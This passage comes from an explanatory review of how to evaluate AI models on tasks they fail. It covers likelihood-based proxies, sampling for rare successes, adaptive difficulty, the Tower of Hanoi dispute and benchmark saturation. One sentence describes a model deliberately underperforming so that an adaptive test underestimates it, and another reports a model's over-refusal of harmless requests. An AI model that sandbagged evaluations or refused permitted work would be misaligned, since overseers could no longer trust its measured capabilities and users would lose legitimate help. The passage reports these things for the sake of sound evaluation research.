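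Partial credit can give early warning only if high partial credit in one generation of models predicts passes in the next. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* suggests that near-misses will be an early signal, but none of these studies tests this. The second version keeps the original 46 tasks, so researchers could check whether newer models first solved the tasks with the most near-misses. They would have to rerun the older models under the new conditions, because the longer time limit and the repairs to faulty tasks could also turn a near-miss into a pass.

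## Measuring how close a failing model is to an expert's solution

Two models that earn no credit on any step get the same step score, but an evaluator can still compare them using an expert's solution. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. The evaluator gives each model the expert's solution and records, at each point, the probability the model assigned to the token the expert wrote next. The model doesn't have to solve anything, so the measurement works even when every attempt fails.

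Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, built 80 measures of this kind. They reason that a model may assign high probability to the crucial steps of a solution, given everything before them, even if it can't yet solve the problem.

### A worked example with six tokens

Suppose an expert's solution ends with "By symmetry, it is zero". The table gives invented results for two models, where rarer tokens have larger weights.

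| Expert's token | Weight | Model A's probability | A's first choice? | Model B's probability | B's first choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By | 0.2 | 95% | Yes | 40% | No |
| symmetry | 1.0 | 10% | No | 35% | Yes |
| , | 0.2 | 98% | Yes | 60% | Yes |
| it | 0.2 | 95% | Yes | 35% | No |
| is | 0.2 | 98% | Yes | 60% | Yes |
| zero | 1.0 | 30% | No | 55% | Yes |

Model A is more likely to write this exact sentence, with a probability of 2.6% against 1.0% for B (the product of the six probabilities). A's cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the tokens, is also better, at 0.61 against 0.77 (lower is better). But A's advantage comes entirely from phrasing. B might have given more probability to "Using symmetry" than to "By symmetry", which makes no difference to the mathematics, while A gave low probability to both the appeal to symmetry and the answer.

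Each of the 80 measures is a weighted average:

score = Σ w_t m_t / Σ w_t

Here m_t is a measurement at token t, and w_t is that token's weight. In this example, m_t is 1 if the expert's token is the model's first choice and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the models tie because each matches four of the six tokens. With the weights in the table, A scores 0.8/2.8, or 0.29, and B scores 2.4/2.8, or 0.86.

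Patel and colleagues combined ten measurements with eight weightings. The measurements include how highly the model ranks the expert's token and how widely it spreads its probability across tokens. Some weightings emphasize rare tokens or places where the model is uncertain.

These scores can rise before a model's first success because each token is judged after a correct beginning taken from the expert's solution, whereas in an ordinary attempt one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Agreement with the expert can therefore differ between two models that almost always fail the whole task, as step scores can. The correct beginning is also a weakness, because it gives the model a position it might never have reached alone.

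### Ranking 18 models and 25 sets of training data

Patel and colleagues first tried to rank 18 open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. Three stronger open models wrote the "expert" solutions, and the researchers did not discard those with wrong answers. They chose or trained each measure on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 15 splits. The table shows the average rank correlation between each measure and the models' real scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

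| Basis for the ranking | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on ordinary web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge, an earlier likelihood measure that also uses the expert model's probabilities | 0.33 |
| One of the 80 measures | 0.54 |
| A combination of three | 0.78 |
| A trained combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

The likelihood a model assigns to an expert's solution is therefore a poor guide by itself. On MMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge, unweighted cross-entropy on the expert solutions had a correlation of only 0.27, compared with 0.88 for the trained combination. When the researchers had to pick a single measure, they most often chose first-choice agreement weighted towards rare tokens, as in the worked example.

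Fitting the combination's weights requires models whose real scores are known. Patel and colleagues used a random 60% of the models for this and then ranked all 18, including those, so the result is better evidence for new tasks than for new models. When the weights were fitted on only one benchmark, the result for the combination of three measures fell to between about 0.36 and 0.70.

The second experiment comes closer to comparing models that all fail. The researchers wanted to predict which of 25 training sets would produce the best billion-parameter model, as measured by ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained models with 4 million to 90 million parameters on each set. Models that small often do no better than guessing on benchmarks, but one measure still put more than 85% of pairs of training sets in the right order, using about a hundred-thousandth of the computation needed to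 train the billion-parameter model. Ranking the sets equally well by the small models' benchmark scores took more than a tenth of the computation needed to train the billion-parameter model, hence the reported 10,000-fold or so saving in computation.

The saving is in training the small models, and it applies only to these multiple-choice tests. Patel and colleagues also picked the winning measure from their library after the fact. That measure gave more weight to common tokens, the opposite of the weighting they most often chose for the 18 reasoning models, so an evaluator can't assume one weighting will suit a new problem.

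A third experiment used early versions of the model OLMo-3-7B to predict its final accuracy after about 18 times as much training. The proxy's average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from cross-entropy and 5.5 for those from the amount of training. The proxy was the most accurate of the three on five of the ten benchmarks. The benchmarks were again multiple-choice tests, and none of the experiments involved agents.

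### Sampling until a rare success appears

The brute-force alternative is to rerun the task until the model passes. By the rule of three, a model that passes on average once in 10,000 attempts needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one pass. With 10,000 attempts, the chance is only 63%.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called PassUntil. The evaluator samples answers until r of them pass, then estimates the pass rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. Hu and colleagues usually set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after at most about 100,000 attempts. The estimate is very rough when r is 1. For example, if the first success comes on the 10,000th attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 2,700.

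They then trained models of increasing size, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Small models that would ordinarily score zero had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which rose steadily with size. The rates fitted the formula

P = e^(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants that depend on the task. If c is 10 and α is 0.5, with size measured relative to the smallest model, the formula gives these values:

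| Relative size | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 64 | 29% |

On a test with 100 such tasks and one attempt at each, the two smaller models would usually score 0 or 1, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly in the third. Before training the largest model, Hu and colleagues used the smaller models' results to predict its score on a set of programming problems to within 0.05%. They also found tasks on which performance accelerated more than the formula allows.

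Sampling many solutions to a short programming problem takes little compute. For agents, 30,000 attempts at a single task would exceed all the runs in the Terminal-Bench 3 record. The verifier must also be almost perfect, or false passes will outnumber such rare successes.

Later methods need fewer samples. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a model's pass rates across a set of problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The method fits this curve to the observed passes and failures, spends more attempts on the hardest problems, and predicts how many problems the model would solve with many more attempts. It needs some successes, because if every attempt at every problem fails, the best-fitting curve puts all the pass rates at zero and the method predicts failure for any number of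 attempts.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by measuring probabilities directly. They wanted to know whether a model that gives no harmful answers in a small test would give one after many more prompts. For each prompt, they computed the probability of a specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model, and extrapolated from the ten highest values. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse tests. They caution that the probability of one particular answer may differ from the probability of any useful answer. Their method also forecasts how the same model will respond to more prompts, whereas early warning of a new capability requires a forecast about the next model.

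### Google DeepMind's expert best-of-N

In its 2024 evaluations of dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind used several fallback methods for tasks that an agent never completed. One was to multiply the probabilities that the model gave to every token of a human-written solution. The product is a lower bound on the chance of success, but it is usually too small to be useful. If the model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 90%, the product is about 10^(−46), even though the expert's token is the model's most likely choice at every step. Patel and colleagues' averages avoid such tiny numbers, but they can't be read as chances of success.

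Another method, expert best-of-N, measures how much help the agent needs. At each step, the evaluator samples N possible actions and ranks them by the model's probability, highest first. An expert picks the first one that would make progress. Choosing the action in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, or a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). If the expert picks the first action, then the third, then the second, the estimated chance of success without help is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1 in 144.

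Unlike a fixed series of hints, this method adapts to what the agent proposes. But *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) points out a flaw in the formula, which assigns a step only a 50% chance of success even when the agent's first proposal is right. An agent whose first proposal is right at all ten steps of a task gets an estimate of 1 in 1,024, although it might succeed every time on its own. In the paper's tests on multi-step tasks with known success rates, the estimates were consistently too low and correlated little with the true rates.

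DeepMind's milestone method estimates an agent's success rate on a whole task by multiplying its success rates at each stage, with every stage started from a prepared state. Højmark and colleagues found the method accurate when the agent had to complete every milestone in order. When any correct final answer counted, the estimates were too low, and the true rate was outside the method's 97.5% interval for seven of ten tasks.

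Testing milestones separately can show more about a model that always fails than testing only the whole task. On DeepMind's task of implementing a research paper, two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), DeepMind put the chance of completing the whole task below 1 in 2,700. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would only show that the chance is below about 9%. The 1 in 2,700 figure assumes that an agent can succeed only by passing through those milestones.

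### Simple tests of the abilities behind long tasks

Evaluators can also give failing models an easier test whose results predict performance on the hard one. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (NeurIPS 2025), Brown, Du Toit and colleagues proposed that long tasks depend on precursor abilities such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability. They wrote programs that generate simple tests of each ability and compared agents' results with their scores on SWE-bench.

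One adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests correlated above 0.8. One of the tests takes about ten steps, while many of the evaluations it correlates with take hundreds. The researchers' model predicted agents' SWE-bench scores correctly but with large error bars.

A high correlation doesn't show that adaptability makes an agent good at repairing software. Stronger agents tend to do better on most tests, so many unrelated tests would also correlate with SWE-bench. Picking the best of several candidate tests also makes its correlation look stronger than it is, particularly with few agents. A more basic problem for early warning is that fitting the relationship requires agents that already have some success on the hard task, so it can't be done for a task that every agent fails.

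### The dispute over emergent abilities

All these methods assume that ability grows gradually while scores are still zero. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. If they are right in general, no measurement of failing models can give reliable warning of a new ability.

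Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that sudden jumps in language models' abilities often come from the scoring. An addition problem scored as right or wrong requires every digit to be correct, so the score stays near zero while accuracy on individual digits improves. When they gave partial credit for correct digits, the improvement looked gradual.

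Hu and colleagues accept that coarse measurement hides progress, but they argue that giving partial credit doesn't explain why complete answers, which matter to users, suddenly become common. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities also care about complete success, because an attack that almost works may do no harm. A smooth measure can address this concern if it predicts the rate of complete success, as PassUntil did on programming problems.

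Later work found that scoring explains some jumps in performance but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in losses on single examples and in internal representations during training. Chance also affects when an ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten training runs at each of several model sizes, changing only the random starting point. The same ability emerged at different times in different runs and never emerged in some of the smaller models. Larger models acquired abilities earlier on average. Even an ideal forecast might therefore give only a probability that the next model will have an ability.

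Evidence on predicting benchmark scores is also mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found predictable improvement in only 39% of the cases it reviewed, and small changes in the experiment could completely change the pattern. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a two-parameter formula closely fits accuracy for models of up to 17 billion parameters, provided that training data grows in proportion to model size.

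*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) identifies one reason why predictions of models' scores on multiple-choice tests fail. A model's choice depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. If the right answer's probability rises from 10% to 30% while a wrong answer's rises from 20% to 40%, the model is still wrong. Similarly, a model can assign more and more probability to the right step in an expert's solution and still assign more to a mistake. Measures that use the rank of the expert's token take this into account, unlike raw likelihood.

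### Hidden probabilities, other routes and missing experts

Most of Patel and colleagues' measures need the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, which developers of closed models generally don't publish. A developer can run the test on its own model, but outside evaluators can't repeat it without special access.

A strong model may also solve the problem in a way the expert didn't. Hu and colleagues give this as a reason why the probability of one solution can't reveal the true success rate. The mismatch is worse for reasoning models because they often explore and backtrack before they answer, while a published human solution usually omits the false starts. Patel and colleagues reduced the mismatch by using reasoning written by other models, but some models may then score higher because they write in a similar style. Half of the 18 models they ranked are built on Qwen3, and one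 of the three expert models belongs to the same family.

They also got better results from the last 1,000 tokens of each solution than from the whole text. By that point the expert may have done most of the difficult work, so the measure could reflect how well a model follows an argument more than whether it could have found one. A model that saw the solution in training would also score highly. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that this is a real risk for public benchmarks.

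Finally, someone has to write the expert solution. In the research summary *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, Patel (2026) expects a handful of expert solutions to be easier to obtain than a full testing environment. That is plausible for most benchmarks but not for problems that nobody has solved. For the most capable models, there is also no stronger model to act as the expert, so people would have to write out their reasoning.

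None of these studies tested whether a measure taken while every model failed a task predicted which model would solve it first. Hu and colleagues came closest by predicting a larger model's score from small models that would ordinarily score zero, but all the models belonged to one carefully controlled series. The 78 certified-unsolved tasks from Terminal-Bench 3 would allow a harder test, because each has a working reference solution. Researchers could score today's open models against those solutions, predict the order in which models will solve the tasks, publish that prediction, and compare it with later results. Many of the solutions may contain only commands, so experts would probably have to add the reasoning behind them first.

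## Dynamic Boundary Evaluation: adjusting difficulty to the model

The methods so far keep a hard task fixed and look for more information in a model's attempts or probabilities. An evaluator can also match the difficulty of the tasks to the model. Attempts are most informative when the model passes about half the time, and a test made of such tasks avoids both zeros and perfect scores. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes a method of this kind called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. It first chooses tasks from an existing bank, as adaptive exams for people do, and generates new ones if the bank doesn't reach the model's level.

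### Choosing questions from a fixed bank

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive selection using only existing questions. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination (how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability) from the published answers of 102 language models to six benchmarks. When a new model takes the test, a program re-estimates its ability after every answer and picks the question that gives the most information at that ability. This information is a²p(1 − p), where a is the question's discrimination and p is the model's chance of answering correctly. The next question is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one.

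They applied this to saved versions of six models from different points in training, and checked whether results on one benchmark predicted rankings on another that tests the same ability. With ten questions, the predicted rank was wrong by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for ten random questions scored by accuracy. With 500 questions, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1, so the method helps most when the test is short. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it gave more valid and stable results than random selection while using fifty times fewer questions.

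The adaptive test also delayed saturation. Over the last 30% of one model's training, accuracy on the commonsense test HellaSwag stopped rising consistently, while the ability estimate kept rising. The adaptive test gave more weight to the hard questions on which the model was still improving.

But a fixed bank can't finely measure models stronger than those used to calibrate it. Questions that none of the 102 models answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a stronger model would quickly reach those questions, and that the test could not then separate the harder ones from the easier ones. Faulty questions are also a bigger risk in this group. Elsewhere in the bank, a wrong answer key tends to show up as low discrimination, and adaptive selection included about 0.01 mislabelled questions per 100, compared with 0.75 for random selection.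 This screening doesn't work on questions that every model fails.

### How the anchor bank works

Each test item in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation combines a plain request with up to three "skills", which are changes that make the request harder. For example, a skill might add a length limit to a writing request, put a harmful request inside a role-play, or pair a factual question with a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

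| Category | What counts as a pass | Requests | Skills | Anchor items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Refusing | 875 | 397 | 293 |
| Over-refusal | Answering a harmless request that looks harmful | 1,500 | 52 | 299 |
| Instruction following | Meeting all the constraints | 823 | 83 | 183 |
| Sycophancy resistance | Keeping to the right answer under pressure | 1,080 | 47 | 416 |

For each category, Wang and colleagues built the bank in four steps:

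1. They generated 500 random combinations of requests and skills.
2. Nine open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, attempted each item 40 times.
3. They kept an item if at least one of the nine passed it between 20% and 80% of the time.
4. They fitted the Rasch curve to the results. The remaining items are the anchors, and their difficulties stay fixed when a new model takes the test.

The third step uses each model's pass rate because the average can mislead. If eight models always pass an item and one always fails, the average is a reasonable-looking 89%, but no model is near its boundary.

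Dynamic Boundary Evaluation tested how much its scale depends on the choice of reference models by removing each of the nine in turn and recalculating the difficulties. The removed model's estimated ability never moved by more than 0.082 logits, or about two percentage points on an item the model had an even chance of passing. The estimated difficulty of some items moved by half a logit or more.

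### Searching for items a model passes half the time

A new model starts with an adaptive test on the anchors. If its estimated ability falls outside the range of the nine reference models, a search for new items begins. In each round, the search program picks a request and some compatible skills, measures the model's pass rate p on the combination, and gives it a reward of

1 − 2|p − 0.5|

Suppose a model passes a plain writing request 95% of the time, 80% of the time with a word limit, and 45% of the time when it also has to avoid a common letter. The rewards are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The program favours requests and skills that have earned high rewards, adding skills when items are too easy and removing them when items are too hard. A prompt that always makes the model fail earns no reward, although it would be the best possible find in ordinary red-teaming, where testers look for prompts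 that make a model misbehave.

To place a new item on the old scale, each of the nine reference models attempts it 40 times. Because the models' abilities are already known, their results determine the item's difficulty. If models with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 pass an item 5, 11 and 20 times out of 40, its difficulty is about 1. The program can then re-estimate the new model's ability from the old and new items together.

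Wang and colleagues checked the search by running it on each of the nine reference models and then calibrating the results on all nine. Stronger models received harder items, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. The average predicted pass rate was mostly close to 50%, though it ranged from 35% to 83%. The predictions were less accurate for individual items, where predicted and observed pass rates typically differed by 14 to 34 points, while chance variation over 40 attempts would account for only about 8. A single ability per category therefore describes only roughly how these models differ.

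### Results for five unseen models

The main test used five models from families not among the nine: Olmo-3-7B, Granite 4.1 8B, phi-4, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Falcon-H1R-7B. For each model in each of the four categories, Wang and colleagues compared the estimate from a simulated adaptive test with the estimate from using every anchor. In the 13 of these 20 cases that were within the range of the reference models, the two estimates differed on average by 0.13 to 0.24 logits, depending on the category. In the seven cases outside that range, the average difference reached 0.74 logits.

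They ran the search in six of those seven cases, adding about 50 items each time.

| Model and category | All anchors | Adaptive test | All anchors plus new items | Adaptive test plus new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R, harmful requests | 3.60 | 4.91 | 3.28 | 3.12 |
| phi-4, harmful requests | 2.19 | 2.76 | 2.26 | 2.80 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, harmful requests | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 2.01 |
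| Falcon-H1R, over-refusal | −2.20 | −1.81 | −2.22 | −2.34 |
| Falcon-H1R, instruction following | 1.38 | 1.28 | 1.76 | 1.99 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, sycophancy | 3.13 | 1.78 | 2.96 | 2.35 |

The new items brought the two estimates closer together in five of the six cases. Some of this convergence is automatic, because both estimates now use the same 50 or so items. The remaining differences, of 0.12 to 0.61 logits, are much larger than the stated standard errors, which are at most 0.05. Those standard errors assume that the item difficulties are exactly right and that the Rasch curve holds.

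The adaptive test's estimate can also fail to show that new items are needed. For sycophancy, the reference models' abilities go up to 2.18. The adaptive test placed Phi-4-reasoning-plus at 1.78, within that range, but the full bank placed it at 3.13. A rule based only on the adaptive estimate would not have triggered a search for new items. In two other cases, the same rule would have triggered a search that the full bank showed to be unnecessary.

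Of the five models, Falcon-H1R scores highest on refusing harmful requests and lowest on answering harmless ones, so much of its apparent safety may be a general tendency to refuse. Testing both kinds of request reveals this, just as pairing impossible tasks with feasible ones reveals a model that always stops.

The calibration step limits how far above the reference models the scale can measure. Falcon-H1R's ability on harmful requests is about 3.3, and the best reference model's is 1.05. On an item that Falcon-H1R passes half the time, the Rasch curve predicts that this reference model would pass about four times in 40 attempts. If a new model were five logits ahead of the best reference model, the reference model would have about a 76% chance of failing all 40 attempts on an item the new model passes half the time, and the item's difficulty would be almost impossible to estimate. Evaluators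 would have to keep adding stronger models to the reference panel.

The method has also been shown to work only on short exchanges with fairly small models. Building one category's bank took 180,000 attempts, far too many for tasks that take an agent hours.

### Tower of Hanoi and the 2025 dispute

Some tasks have a setting that controls their difficulty, so a program can generate them at any level without a bank or a search. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2^n − 1 moves. Three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and twenty need 1,048,575.

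In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with 25 samples at each size. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to almost zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help.

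Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving ability. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, went further and called the chances of such models reaching artificial general intelligence "truly remote", though it acknowledged that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test design. Each move takes about ten tokens, so the limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not 13. Some models stopped listing moves and wrote that the pattern continued. When Lawsen instead asked for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models were highly accurate, though he ran only a small number of trials. The most serious error was in River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about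 who may be left together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the test gave models a score of zero for not solving it.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. They argued that the main result still stood. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves, long before the token limit. Lawsen also accepts that most models collapsed well below that limit and suggests that they cut their answers short. Stopping early could explain an unfinished answer, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

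A replication supported part of each side's case. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that it never had to write a long answer. It still began to fail at around eight disks. But it solved River Crossing puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the puzzles had a solution.

### Small errors and long tasks

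Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different explanation for the collapse. They gave models a simple rule for choosing each move, so there was nothing to work out, and numbered the disks in random order to rule out memorized solutions. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. They propose that small errors in how a model attends to earlier text build up until they tip it into a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, one for the noise rate r and one for how many kinds of error compete with the right answer. When the second number is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

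1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table applies this to whole towers, with an invented noise rate of 0.0001, and compares it with a model that has a constant 0.5% chance of error per move.

| Disks | Moves | Constant chance of error | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% | 4% |

Accuracy in the last column drops from nearly perfect to nearly zero over four disks, though the model's reasoning hasn't changed. The drop is sharp partly because each added disk doubles the length of the task. The formula fit most of the eight kinds of task that Raju and Netrapalli tested. It failed for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because the model switched methods as the numbers got longer.

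If slips cause the collapse, catching them should change where it occurs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of many model calls that completed a task of more than a million steps, the length of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, without a mistake. As with ARC-AGI-3, the measured limit depended on the scaffold as well as the model.

Later models don't all show the same pattern. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded at rearranging stacks of blocks, and that its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the plan instead of shrinking. But in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine adjustable puzzles. They report sharp drops on all nine puzzles, often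 of more than 50%.

They define the collapse point as the level at which accuracy falls fastest. Every S-shaped curve, including the Rasch curve, has such a point, so finding one doesn't show that reasoning has broken down. Their published procedure for checking one puzzle, Checker Jumping, also accepts jumps over a piece of the same colour, which the rules forbid.

### What else changes when the dial turns

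Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi makes the solution longer, but each move is no harder. A low score on a large tower may therefore reflect losing track of the position, accumulated slips, or a refusal to write out a thousand moves. An evaluator who wants to measure planning needs a way to make the decisions harder while keeping the answer short. Asking for a program instead of a list of moves shortens the answer, but then the test measures whether the model knows a famous algorithm.

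A setting meant to control difficulty may not track it. In the replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, the hardest River Crossing puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, while the model had little trouble with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Utsho and colleagues use a standard logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Random instances of it are hardest at about 4.26 conditions per variable. Generated tasks therefore need measured difficulties, as in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, and proof that each one has a solution. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi because it can be solved at every size.

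Developers can also use a generator to produce unlimited practice material. New instances prevent a model from memorizing answers, but it can still learn the template. This may be one reason Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between templated benchmarks and others. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that familiarity affected their own results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves, perhaps because River Crossing examples are rarer online. Evaluators can test for template learning by disguising the puzzle or changing a rule and checking whether the score drops.

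Adaptive tests are also easy to fail on purpose. A model that hides its ability gets easier and easier items and ends up with an estimate that is low but looks precise. An evaluator can look for inconsistent results, such as failures on easy items alongside passes on much harder ones.

### Extrapolating to tasks that every model fails

If every model fails a set of tasks, an adaptive test can lower the difficulty to a level where their results differ. Suppose a test on easier tasks gives two models abilities of 0 and 1. If the original tasks have a difficulty of 7, the Rasch curve predicts pass rates of about 0.09% and 0.25%. The test measured the models' ranking on the easier tasks, but these two pass rates are extrapolations, because neither model has been observed passing a task at the original difficulty.

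The difficulty of 7 is a guess. When a reference model fails a task 40 times out of 40, the rule of three puts its pass rate below about 7.5%. The task is therefore at least 2.5 logits above the model's ability, but it could be three logits above or ten. Evaluators can also measure difficulty by how long a task takes humans, which they can do before any model has passed it.

The extrapolation also assumes that the hard tasks need the same ability as the easy ones and separate models equally well. If the hard tasks separate models only half as well, the weaker model's predicted pass rate rises from 0.09% to about 3%. If they require something new, such as knowledge of a particular field, the model that is weaker on the easy tasks could be the first to pass the hard ones.

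Evaluators can narrow the gap by deriving the easier tasks from the hard ones, such as by removing one requirement at a time or adding hints. If every model passes one version and fails the next, the change between them probably caused the failures, and versions in between might separate the models. Evaluators can then test the extrapolation by estimating abilities from all but the hardest versions, predicting pass rates on the hardest ones, and comparing those predictions with later models' results.

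## Contests and speed-ups: scores with no upper limit

When success is a matter of degree, evaluators can change the score instead of adapting the tasks to the model. Programs that finish in five seconds and 50 seconds both pass a one-minute limit, but recording their run times distinguishes them. A model can keep improving on such a score even after it has beaten the task's author.

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored published runs from eight agent benchmarks to find out how much saturation comes from the scoring. They found that pass/fail scores are too coarse to separate neighbouring entries on a leaderboard and give no credit for beating the reference solution.

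### Ties on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0

Dong and colleagues divided each leaderboard into tiers of agents that the benchmark can't distinguish. Going down the ranking, they started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the top agent in the current tier.

In September 2024, the top ten agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 percentage points and three tiers. Two years later they spanned 3.6 points and formed one tier, as did the top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0. None of the 45 pairs on either leaderboard differed significantly. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between agents adjacent in the SWE-bench Verified ranking was 1.4. The agents still had tasks left to solve, since each solved less than 81% and all ten together solved 91%.

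Verifier errors were larger than these gaps. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had found tests that rejected valid repairs, but the tests also accept bad ones. Stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing repairs, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. Correcting the scores reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs in the ranking. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so their original order was mostly noise. The correction was more useful for identifying the leading group, which shrank from 23 of the top 30 agents to five.

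Better verifiers, more tasks and more attempts help make scores less coarse, and evaluators can report tiers instead of exact ranks. Scores with no upper limit mainly address the second fault, that models get no credit for beating the reference.

### Raising the bar on ALE-Bench

ALE-Bench consists of 40 optimization contests, in which programs compete for the best score. Its official measure, average contest performance, separates the top ten of 145 models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues re-scored the same runs as pass/fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten merged into one tier. Giving partial credit for results below the pass mark didn't separate them, but giving extra credit for results above it restored the three tiers. With only 40 tasks, the evidence for at least two tiers is much stronger than the evidence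 for a third.

When a benchmark saturates, its designers usually make a harder version. To test this remedy, Dong and colleagues changed the standard for passing and compared 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 released later. Some of the release dates are estimates.

| Scoring rule | Tiers in earlier top ten | Tiers in later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
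| Pass at the median human's level | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass at the contest winner's level | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass at a level tuned to the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Partial credit up to the median human | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Linear score, no limit | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Percentile among earlier models | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Log-ratio score, clipped at 3 | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Setting the pass mark at the contest winner's level separates the newest models, but 89% of the earlier models and 73% of the later ones then score zero on every task. With the lower pass mark it replaced, the best models nearly always passed. Choosing a separate pass mark for each task didn't help either, but using six per task separated the top ten later models into three tiers. A continuous score extends this idea to any number of pass marks.

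The experiment only raises the pass thresholds on the same tasks. A real new version would usually also add harder tasks, which might separate the models better.

### The log-ratio score

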